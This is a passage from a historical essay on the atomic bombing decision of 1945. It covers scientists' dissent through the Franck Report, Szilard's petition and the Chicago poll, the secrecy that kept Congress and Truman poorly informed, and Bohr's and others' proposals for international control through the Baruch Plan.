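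That mistake affected their advice. They expected the first bombs to be small and inefficient, and doubted that they would break Japan's will to resist, especially since ordinary bombing had already burned its largest cities. Japan offered to surrender on 10 August, four days after Hiroshima. *A Report to the Secretary of War*, the later published version by Franck, Hughes, Szilard and colleagues, omits this doubt, so readers who know only that text may think the committee did not address whether the attack would work.

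The claim about trust is the hardest to test. The war was followed by an arms race, with no agreement on international control. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, calls the scientists prescient and notes that nine countries had nearly 14,000 nuclear weapons by 2020. But the committee had predicted an arms race after any revelation of the bomb unless governments reached an agreement, so the race does not show that the surprise attack prevented an agreement. Truman and Stimson were already thinking of asking for Soviet concessions in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria in return for a nuclear partnership. Stalin already knew from his spies about the project and that his allies had hidden it from him. A demonstration would not have removed either source of mistrust.

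Byrnes had predicted the opposite. Szilard recalled him saying that spring that possessing the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. That did not happen, so the government's prediction proved no better than the scientists'.

Delay might have gained something, but less than the committee hoped, since Moscow already had solid information about the project. Stalin gave the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima, which suggests that the committee was right about how much it mattered to see the weapon work. No one knows how long he would have waited if the Americans had kept quiet after their July test.

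### Where historians still disagree

The Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* (1957) records that Stimson's article did not silence his critics. Historians have continued to dispute most of what he said, including whether wartime casualty estimates support his figure of over a million. In June 1945 an Army planner derided an estimate of 500,000.

Historians also disagree about whether anyone weighed the question that Franck's committee wanted the country's highest leaders to consider. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin have argued that Truman made a real decision between diplomacy and force. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Groves's biographer Norris describes the decision as one not to override existing plans. In *Four Days in May*, Malloy (2023) notes that even the date of the decision is in dispute. The closest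 thing to a presidential directive is an order of 25 July, approved by Stimson, to the commander of the Army's strategic air forces.

Truman wrote in his journal that same day that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Most scholars have not taken this at face value, and some have suggested that he was deceiving himself. Wellerstein has recently argued that it is most sensible to assume Truman believed it and was mistaken. He also doubts Truman understood that the Army would drop two bombs in quick succession. On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, Truman would not have known enough to consider the scientists' argument properly even if somebody had shown it to him.

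Historians also disagree about how much relations with the Soviet Union influenced the decision to use the bomb. In May 1945 Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy. Alperovitz argues that officials hoped to intimidate Moscow and passed over other ways of ending the war. Other historians accept that officials saw a diplomatic advantage but think their main purpose was to end the war quickly.

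Nobody has settled whether Japan would have surrendered without the bombs. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war. Stimson cited a report by the same Survey as evidence that the bomb had been the controlling factor in the surrender. Alperovitz believes a promise to keep the Emperor, together with the Soviet attack on 9 August, would have been enough. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even if Truman had made the promise, and Richard Frank stresses that the Japanese army wanted terms that no Allied government could have accepted.

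## How secrecy limited the debate over use

Franck's committee wanted the country's leaders to treat the use of the bomb as a question of long-range policy. Only people who knew about the bomb could discuss that question, and Groves's rule had kept their number small. Seven members of Congress knew enough to secure its funding. Truman learned of the bomb less than four months before the Army used it. A few hundred scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge understood the weapon, but they had no reliable way to reach the President and knew little about the war he was trying to end.

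### What officials told Congress

On 18 February 1944, Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the project's history and cost, Bush described how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall explained how it might help win the war. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the legislators promised unreserved support and agreed to get the money through committee without disclosing its purpose. In June, Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges heard much the same briefing and promised to prevent public discussion.

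Congress approved $800 million that year under the heading "expediting production", according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. She read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody questioned the item. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the June meeting and warned not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before. That left him poorly equipped to argue with Bush, and neither account of the briefings mentions anyone asking whether the country should use such a weapon.

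Albert Engel, the congressman who threatened to hold up the budget in 1945, knew even less. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described the quarrel to Stimson on 25 February in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and that the President had ordered it, but he had refused to answer several other questions. On 24 February he and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues, and Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself. He may have said this to protect the secret, since Groves talked to him about using the bomb only a few weeks later. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out how the department was spending public money and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

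They then argued about land, housing and roads, because Engel did not know what the factories made and could ask about little else. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of costs, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel toured Oak Ridge in May. The Interim Committee, which discussed targets that month, had no member from Congress.

### What Truman knew

Truman had also been refused access to the project as a senator. Patterson reminded Stimson that the War Department had once stopped the committee Truman chaired, which investigated waste in war spending, from visiting the Hanford site. Edmondson says that Stimson in effect asked Truman to trust him. Two years later Roosevelt died, and Stimson had to explain the project to Truman, who was now President.

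Groves began his summary for Stimson of 23 April 1945 by saying that the bomb should be "a decisive factor in winning the present war more quickly". When Stimson had his long talk with Truman about the bomb two days later, its builders already expected to use it.

Wellerstein argues that Truman remained poorly informed until the bombs fell. He told Thomas (2026), in an interview in *Q&A*, that he began to doubt officials had briefed the President in detail when he stopped assuming that unrecorded conversations had taken place. He has found no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the order to bomb Japan. Stimson and Marshall approved the order, and he suggests that they "would not necessarily have thought that Truman wanted or needed to see it". In his book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein concludes that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. He traces Truman's belief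 that the target would be purely military to the one major decision the President did make, to spare Kyoto.

*Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross 2026) calls the book a major contribution, but the book's argument depends partly on missing documents, and Wellerstein grants that the record has gaps. Most historians assume somebody must have shown Truman the order. Even on their view, though, he got his information from a few officials who had long expected to use the bomb.

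### Two versions of a petition

Szilard tried to get around those officials. In the spring of 1945 he gave James Byrnes a memorandum, but Byrnes refused to show it to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard then decided that the scientists should at least put their opposition on record. He had guessed that a test was close when the project suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

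In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called them "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He wrote that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods Americans had condemned when Germany used them against England, and that atomic bombs would take the world much further in that direction. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the petition.

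The next day he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Szilard explained in the cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) that he had left out arguments from expediency because a short petition could not do them justice. He thought the chance of influencing events might be small. But many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes, even though protest there had been dangerous. He argued that American scientists had less excuse for silence because they risked only annoying their superiors.

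Szilard also argued that because the public did not know the country faced a choice, the people who worked on the bomb were the only "sample of the population" able to form and declare an opinion. They were a poor sample, since most were young, highly educated and under no duty to fight in Japan. But he was right that nobody else outside the government could speak, and that was a reason to listen to them.

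Some colleagues objected to Szilard's wording, and he rewrote the petition to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, replaced the request for a simple ban with a conditional one. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published their surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If that happened, it asked him to decide the question himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

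The petition's moral argument began with the reason for building the bomb, which was fear of a German atomic attack. Germany's defeat had removed that danger. Szilard conceded that atomic attacks might be effective but held that they could not be justified against a country that did not know what surrender would mean. A nation that set the precedent might also bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". He also argued that America's lead in atomic power carried an "obligation of restraint", and that if Americans violated it, they would find it harder to bring the weapon under control. This is close to the reasoning of the Franck Report, so the petition was not quite as purely moral as Szilard had promised in his covering letter.

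Seventy people in Chicago signed the final version of the petition, including Szilard, Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director. Many of the others were junior chemists and physicists, research assistants or technicians, and about a dozen worked in biology or health. Franck, Seaborg and Rabinowitch did not sign, although they had helped produce the Franck Report a month earlier.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

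Wigner carried Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at Clinton Laboratories signed their own text. It recommended that before using the bomb "without restriction" the government should describe and demonstrate the weapon's power and give Japan time to consider the consequences of fighting on. This went further than Szilard's final version, which did not ask anyone to tell Japan about the bomb.

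Howard Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, examined the originals in the National Archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts 67 signatures from Oak Ridge, where an earlier writer had reported 88. Gest reports that the Army stopped the petition there and that a colonel reprimanded Wigner. The officers objected that the petition implied the bomb was nearly ready. They had a point, since it was a secret document about a weapon that Japan did not know existed. But the same objection would have ruled out any written protest against using the bomb.

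Gest puts the total number of signers at about 152, including the 18 people who signed an earlier petition dated 13 July. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that compartmentalization limited the number, because most employees did not know enough about their work to consider signing. If about 1 percent of employees knew what the project was for, as Wellerstein guesses, the signers made up roughly an eighth of everyone who could have had an opinion.

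The petition's signers included nobody from Los Alamos, where knowledge of the bomb was most widespread. Edward Teller received the petition there and consulted Oppenheimer about circulating it. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had told him that scientists knew too little to "meddle in political pressure of that kind", and that he was ashamed of having given in. Gest cites Martin Sherwin's view that Teller had never really disagreed with Oppenheimer, which is a reason to treat Teller's account with caution. Gest also corrects the common story that Oppenheimer forbade the petition. Oppenheimer seems only to have talked Teller out of circulating it.

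A few weeks before he advised Teller to keep quiet, Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's recommendation for direct military use, in which its members disclaimed any special competence on political questions. If lack of competence was a reason for Teller to keep quiet, it applied to the Panel as well, though the government had asked for the Panel's opinion.

### Groves writes to Lord Cherwell

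On July 4, 1945, Szilard wrote to his colleagues that they could protest without serious risk. The same day, Groves was looking for evidence against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. Lindemann was Churchill's scientific adviser and had once employed Szilard at Oxford. Groves wrote that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security", and said he himself was collecting the facts to prevent "any unjustified action". If Szilard had revealed secrets at that meeting, Groves might have been able to charge him under the Espionage Act.

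Cherwell replied on 12 July that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had complained about compartmentalization and expressed worry about an arms race. But when Cherwell asked about a point from their work at Oxford, Szilard refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government.

The timing of Groves's letter suggests a connection to the petition, but he did not mention the petition and had distrusted Szilard since 1942, so the letter may have had other causes. The museum places the inquiry after the bombing of Japan, but the letter's date shows that Groves began it while Szilard was still collecting signatures.

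### The Chicago poll

Compton wanted a broader measure of opinion and asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to conduct a poll. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective, militarily, for a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
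| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly by experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some members of their groups. Each voter put a number in an envelope, and Daniels had the question sheets returned and destroyed. He did not poll the Argonne Laboratory, where the Met Lab ran its reactors, or the Patent Division. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. He dated the ballot Thursday, 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, places the ballot before the New Mexico test, and Thursday,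 12 July would fit.

The most popular choice, a "military demonstration in Japan," is also the hardest to interpret. It could mean exploding a bomb over open country where Japanese officers could see it. It could also mean holding back the other bombs after dropping one on a naval base, or even on a city with a war plant. The words "before full use" suggest that some limited use would come first. The voters read the question one at a time, with nobody to explain it, so the 69 people who chose this option may not have agreed on what it meant.

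Later writers have used those 69 votes on both sides of the debate. Nichols, in a 1987 memoir that Gest quotes, added them to the votes for the first option and concluded that 61 percent favoured using the bomb on Japan "in a military setting". *U.S. News & World Report* added them to the votes for the third option in 1960 and reported that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. Only 15 percent chose the procedure closest to what the government did. But a defender of the government could say that Hiroshima fit the second option, since Japan then had three days in which it might have surrendered. Most of the voters probably wanted a longer pause, though Daniels did not ask.

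### From Compton to the file

Szilard wanted to send the petition directly to the White House. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, and Szilard's colleagues pressed him to agree. On 19 July Szilard gave the petition to Compton, with one copy in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorized to open the President's mail.

Compton passed the package to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the date of the order to use the bomb. Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments" to help "control the individual activities" of scientists with political ideas and keep them within proper channels. He thought the papers as a whole supported the plans for using the bomb, and he cited the first two results of the Daniels poll as proof. He left out the 39 percent who chose one of the other three procedures.

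Groves kept the package for another week. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put it in the secret file. When Gest examined the envelope addressed to Truman, he saw that it had been torn open roughly and had no sign of official receipt. The sheet inside had twelve signatures.

In May 1946 R. Gordon Arneson, an Army captain who had kept the Interim Committee's records, wrote that the petition had not been forwarded because the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, the project's scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country.

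The last reason was weak, since Washington had reached Stimson in Germany with the bomb's schedule a week earlier. Stimson may also have been back by then. Gest writes in one place that he was still in Europe on 1 August and in another that he had returned on 30 July. The argument about the Panel was better, since the Panel had told the Interim Committee that scientists disagreed, though in a few sentences and only to explain why it rejected a demonstration. Arneson also described the petition as urging the government not to use the bomb in the present war. That roughly fits the 3 July version, but Szilard had since made his request conditional.

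After Hiroshima, Szilard told the Manhattan District that he intended to make the petition public. By his account, an officer telephoned to say that Groves wanted it reclassified "Secret". Szilard asked for the reason in writing and received a three-page letter, also stamped "Secret". The officer supposed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work. That reason concerned embarrassment rather than security. The Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the classification of one copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) in July 1957, according to the stamp on it, while Gest dates the release to September 1958.

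The signers may also have suffered for their protest. The National Archives holds two lists of them, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, in which somebody marked each person "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date the person left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of the petition online, concludes that officials drew up the lists to retaliate. His suspicion is reasonable, but thousands of people left the project after the war for ordinary reasons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signers continued to work on weapons, because many could not get a clearance and others no longer wanted to do such work.

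### Cutting the Franck Report

Franck's committee did get its report published, though not in full. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. The following month the Manhattan District sent him eight changes, and in May the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had helped to found, printed the censored text. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared this version with an almost complete copy in the archives.

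Some of the changes protected technical information. The censors removed mentions of thorium, which a reactor can turn into bomb material and which Groves had been secretly trying to buy up around the world. They also changed the committee's claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a German rocket to "a thousand" times, perhaps because readers could have inferred the hydrogen bomb from the larger number.

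Other cuts had no technical purpose. The censors removed a statement that the way the United States first revealed the weapon might be of "fateful importance", and a warning that surprise use could destroy the chances of an international agreement. They also removed the closing appeal to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-range policy. The committee did not want the decision left to "military tacticians alone", but the censors substituted a milder phrase about considerations of military tactics.

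Somebody crossed out one more sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it on microfilm. In 2014 he found the original, where a typist had also typed x's over the words. As far as he can make out, the committee had written that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", and "nascent" is the only word he is unsure of.

Wellerstein thinks the motives for the cuts were mostly political, since Congress was then debating who should control atomic energy. The officer who passed on the request had noted that it was evidently meant to show that scientists had foreseen the political problems. The cuts weakened that evidence. Readers in 1946 could still see that the committee had opposed a surprise attack and proposed a demonstration, but they saw less of how strongly its members had felt.

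### What the scientists did not know

Secrecy also weakened the scientists' own arguments. Until Germany surrendered, many of them did not know which country the bomb was for. Seaborg told the nuclear policy writer Arjun Makhijani that, as far as he could recall, they had expected Germany to be the target until the spring of 1945. Officials had been discussing a Japanese target since May 1943. Scientists who had joined out of fear of Hitler might have begun to argue about Japan two years earlier if they had known this.

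Szilard and Franck knew even less about how the war in the Pacific might end. In July, American codebreakers read cables in which Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, instructed his ambassador in Moscow to seek Soviet help in ending the war, while insisting that Japan would fight on if the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. These messages would have strengthened Szilard's request that the Allies publish their terms. But intercepted military messages showed Japan preparing for an invasion by reinforcing Kyushu, where American troops were due to land in November. Neither man had access to any of these messages, and without the invasion plans they could not have estimated how many people might die because of a delay.

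The Scientific Panel also lacked the information it needed. At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer admitted that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They did not know whether Japan could be made to surrender by other means, and they assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. Although they had better access to information than Szilard, they were also guessing when they endorsed military use.

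### If Truman had read the petition

The petition probably would not have prevented the attack on Hiroshima. Bard, who had dissented from the Interim Committee's advice, had far better standing than Szilard. After leaving the Navy Department on 1 July, he argued to Truman in person that the Navy's blockade had made a full invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully, and the plans did not change. Gest, who signed the petition, agrees with Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum to stop.

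Truman's advisers would also have had an easy answer to Szilard's main condition, since the Allies had set out surrender terms in the Potsdam ultimatum and Japan had not accepted them. Szilard could have objected that the ultimatum left the Emperor's fate unsettled, but the government had formally met much of his condition. The Oak Ridge petition would have been harder to answer, because the Allies had neither described the bomb to Japan nor demonstrated it.

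Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Clifford nonetheless thought that Truman never heard the full argument for one, because he was at Potsdam or at sea in those weeks. Hindsight may also have shaped Truman's recollection. He once told reporters that the bomb had been just a bigger gun, so the moral responsibilities Szilard raised might not have troubled him deeply.

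If Truman believed that the target was purely military, as Wellerstein suggests, a petition might have mattered by informing him about the target, whatever he thought of its argument. Had he known in July what made him stop the atomic attacks on 10 August, he might have questioned the choice of Hiroshima, or at least asked how soon a second bomb would follow. But the petition waiting in Stimson's office would not have made this clear to him. Szilard had removed his lines about destroying Japanese cities when he revised it, and the final version mentions cities only as places that a future arms race would endanger.

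## Bohr's case for openness between nations

In 1944, Niels Bohr told both Churchill and Roosevelt what he thought the bomb would do to the world. He wanted them to talk to the Soviet Union about controlling atomic weapons before anyone had built one. Less than a month after Bohr met Roosevelt, the two leaders rejected a proposal he had not made and ordered officials to make sure he was not leaking secrets.

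Bohr spent the first years of the war in occupied Denmark and knew nothing of the American and British project until he escaped to England in the autumn of 1943. In a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) published in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer said that Bohr's first serious question at Los Alamos was whether the bomb was "really big enough". Bohr apparently meant big enough to change what nations would risk in a war.

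### The argument

Bohr made his case in a secret memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and added to it in a second memorandum dated 24 March 1945. Bohr (1950) printed long passages from both in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*.

Bohr expected the American lead to be short because the project, though immense, had turned out much smaller than people might have expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to make fissile material. By 1945 he thought that any nation with great industrial resources might soon have enormous destructive power. He told Roosevelt that without an agreement on control, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. Oppenheimer thought Bohr had somewhat overestimated how quickly production would get easier. But Bohr's argument depends only on some other country being able to catch up, as the Soviet Union did.

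Bohr feared a secret nuclear arms race. An ordinary treaty could not prevent it, because a country could sign one and go on making bombs in a closed factory. Effective control would require countries to exchange scientific information and open their industry, and even their military preparations, to one another. No government would do that unless it could be sure its rivals were doing the same, and it had little reason to trust them until they had opened up.

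Bohr proposed starting non-binding talks early. In 1944 the Soviet Union was still an ally, though he did not expect the alliance to survive the peace. Nobody had a bomb yet, so a proposal to control it could be taken as friendly advice. If the Americans waited until their preparations were far advanced, the same proposal might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". He thought the talks would be useful in themselves, because governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would give up. The West could offer a share in peaceful atomic energy as well as security.

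The Franck Report also called for an agreement, but it proposed winning trust through the way the United States first showed the bomb to the world. Bohr wanted Soviet leaders to hear about the bomb privately before then.

### What Bohr wanted to tell Stalin

A government can tell another that it is working on a bomb without explaining how the bomb works. In March 1945 Bohr wrote that the first talks need only cover what each government would do if the possibilities of atomic physics, already commonly known in outline, became real. Stalin would have learned from such talks that his allies took the bomb seriously, but not how to make plutonium or set off an implosion.

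Handing over designs would be a much larger step, because it could save the other country years of work. Byers writes that Bohr urged the Allies to consider sharing the technology openly with all nations, but Bohr's memoranda do not ask for that as a first step. He did want an eventual agreement, binding on every country, that would give all of them full access to scientific discoveries and give inspectors access to every major factory.

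A public announcement would have reached Germany and Japan as well as Moscow. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr did not want to tell the world anything until governments had agreed and the bomb existed. When Einstein learned that Bohr had failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists they knew in other countries. Bohr refused because of wartime security. Theodore Hall, by contrast, had approached Soviet representatives that autumn on his own initiative.

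Roosevelt needed British consent to tell Stalin about the bomb, even privately. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he and Churchill had promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 that neither country would tell third parties about it unless both agreed. Bohr therefore had to persuade Churchill as well.

### Churchill, Roosevelt and Hyde Park

In London, Bohr had the support of Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who was in charge of the British bomb project. In Washington, Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of the President, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and found him interested. Bohr took this news to London in April. There he received a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to Russia, and concluded that the Russians were interested in atomic work. He sent a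 friendly but cautious reply and did not go.

Bohr's meeting with Churchill that spring went badly. Lord Cherwell, who was also there, had not prepared the Prime Minister, and Bohr, who was hard to follow even at his best, could hardly get a word out. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), written on 22 May, he worried that he had given the wrong impression. He assured Churchill that he had not meant to comment on the arrangements between Britain and America, and reported that Roosevelt saw both grave dangers and opportunities in the project. He mentioned future competition and control but did not name the Soviet Union.

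Churchill would probably have rejected Bohr's proposal even if Bohr had explained it more clearly. Churchill feared the Soviet Union and wanted Britain and America to keep the peace after the war by holding the bomb jointly. Bohr was asking him to put that monopoly at risk.

Roosevelt seemed more receptive. Bohr saw him in late August and came away greatly encouraged. Bohr later called it a long conversation, though Roosevelt told Bush he had seen Bohr only briefly. Afterwards Bohr sent a note suggesting that scientists who had known one another before the war might help prepare the ground. Kapitsa had just invited Bohr to Russia, so the note could sound like an offer to talk to Soviet physicists himself, and Oppenheimer suspected that it did harm.

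In September Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short note of what they had agreed. It is dated 18 September, though a handwritten comment on the British copy says "actually 19th". The note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), refers to the project by its British code name, "Tube Alloys". The two leaders rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to international control, and said the matter should stay "of the utmost secrecy". They agreed to keep working together on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat. In the last paragraph they called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

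Bohr had suggested a private approach to Stalin, not informing the world. Oppenheimer blamed the rejection of Bohr's proposal on a "substantial if not total misunderstanding". That is probably true of Roosevelt, but Churchill would have rejected a private approach just as firmly.

Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to his advisers, so Truman became President without knowing about it. American officials then had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask London for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The text that the State Department later published leaves out the paragraph about Bohr.

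On 22 September Roosevelt asked Bush and Cherwell how far Bohr had been brought into the project, whether he was trustworthy, and how Frankfurter knew about it. Both men vouched for Bohr. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, summarized Bohr's ideas as he understood them: immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would maintain by controlling the bomb. The last of these was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush, the President's chief scientific adviser on the bomb, knew Bohr's ideas only at second hand because he had not been part of the conversation about its future. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written the next day, Bush reported that he and Groves, unlike Churchill and Roosevelt, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

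### Bush and Conant reach a similar view

Bush and Conant had been thinking along similar lines independently of Bohr. They wrote to Stimson about postwar policy on 19 September, the date noted on the British copy of the Hyde Park agreement. Three days later, Bush told Roosevelt that scientists everywhere would publish freely on the subject after the war, and that he hoped the Russians would take part. Because Cherwell was in the room, Bush did not mention his main worry, that too close a partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia.

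He was franker with Stimson on 25 September, according to another memorandum he wrote to Conant, also printed by Atomic Archive. He said that if Britain and America tried to control the peace by keeping the bomb to themselves, Russia might make extraordinary efforts to develop its own in secret, which could lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He thought complete scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely. Stimson seemed largely to agree but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain it.

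At Stimson's urging, Bush and Conant then wrote a fuller analysis. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, whereas Groves thought it would need twenty. They proposed that countries exchange all scientific information through an international organization, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the plan to Roosevelt.

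Bush and Conant's plan required almost as much openness as Bohr's. The main difference was timing. They were designing a system for after the war, while Bohr wanted somebody to speak to Stalin at once. Oppenheimer thought this set Bohr apart from the many officials and scientists who also favoured international control.

### Stimson changes his mind

At Potsdam in July 1945 Stimson had advised Truman to move slowly, because no control system could rely on a country ruled by its secret police. By September he had concluded that the United States could not wait. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September (Stimson, 1945) proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly, after consulting Britain. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if both countries did the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed never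 to use one without the others' consent, and it might share the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Stimson admitted that this could help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner. He thought it mattered less whether they needed four years or twenty than whether they would be willing partners when they had it. He warned that negotiating with them while "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase their distrust and make them work harder to build a bomb. He also argued that the Soviets would not take a proposal seriously if it came from a large conference that included many small nations.

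Truman's Cabinet discussed the memorandum on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the Department of Energy, the discussion turned from Stimson's main point, a direct approach, to whether to share information about the bomb. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, called the bomb "the property of the American people". Polls that month found that some 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* backed Stimson, but most of the Cabinet was unenthusiastic. As at Hyde Park, a proposal for talks had met with an objection to giving away secrets.

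James Byrnes, now Secretary of State, still hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and conceded little. In November Byrnes turned to Bush, who proposed a three-stage plan through the United Nations. Nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information under an inspection system, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peace. Truman liked the idea, and Britain and Canada joined him in calling for a United Nations commission, the large international forum that Stimson had warned against.

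### An international owner

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under-Secretary, to work out a policy. Acheson relied on consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. One of the consultants, Oppenheimer, did much to shape their report, which the State Department released in March.

The State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that "the element of rivalry between nations" made inspection unworkable as the sole means of control. If a country could legally run its own enrichment plant to make reactor fuel, it could use the same plant to make material for bombs. Inspectors would have to keep track of all the uranium and guess at the owner's intentions, while the owner would have every reason to outwit them.

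They proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority would run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and every other operation that could lead directly to a bomb. Countries and private firms could do safe work, such as research, under license. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, this would have made violations much easier to recognize. If inspectors found a national enrichment plant, they would not have to prove its purpose, because having one would break the agreement.

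The consultants hoped to widen the range of safe work by "denaturing" bomb material, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element to make it less suitable for a weapon. Separating the isotopes again would take plants like those at Oak Ridge. But in a statement that the State Department released in April, a group of project scientists warned that denaturing could not by itself prevent atomic war. Building such plants and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, and much less if a country already had the plants ready.

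Under the consultants' plan, the United States would gradually have given up its monopoly by handing over its knowledge and some of its plants. They argued that the monopoly would end anyway and that the plan would only speed this up.

Bohr was unhappy with the report because it did not put openness at its centre. Oppenheimer thought the result might have been much the same, since American staff officers said the plan could work only if no country kept secret military installations.

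### Why the negotiations failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman who had served several presidents, to present the plan. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the new United Nations commission on 14 June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the international authority but added that violations would certainly be punished and that no great power could veto the punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted on almost any issue, and the veto was its main protection.

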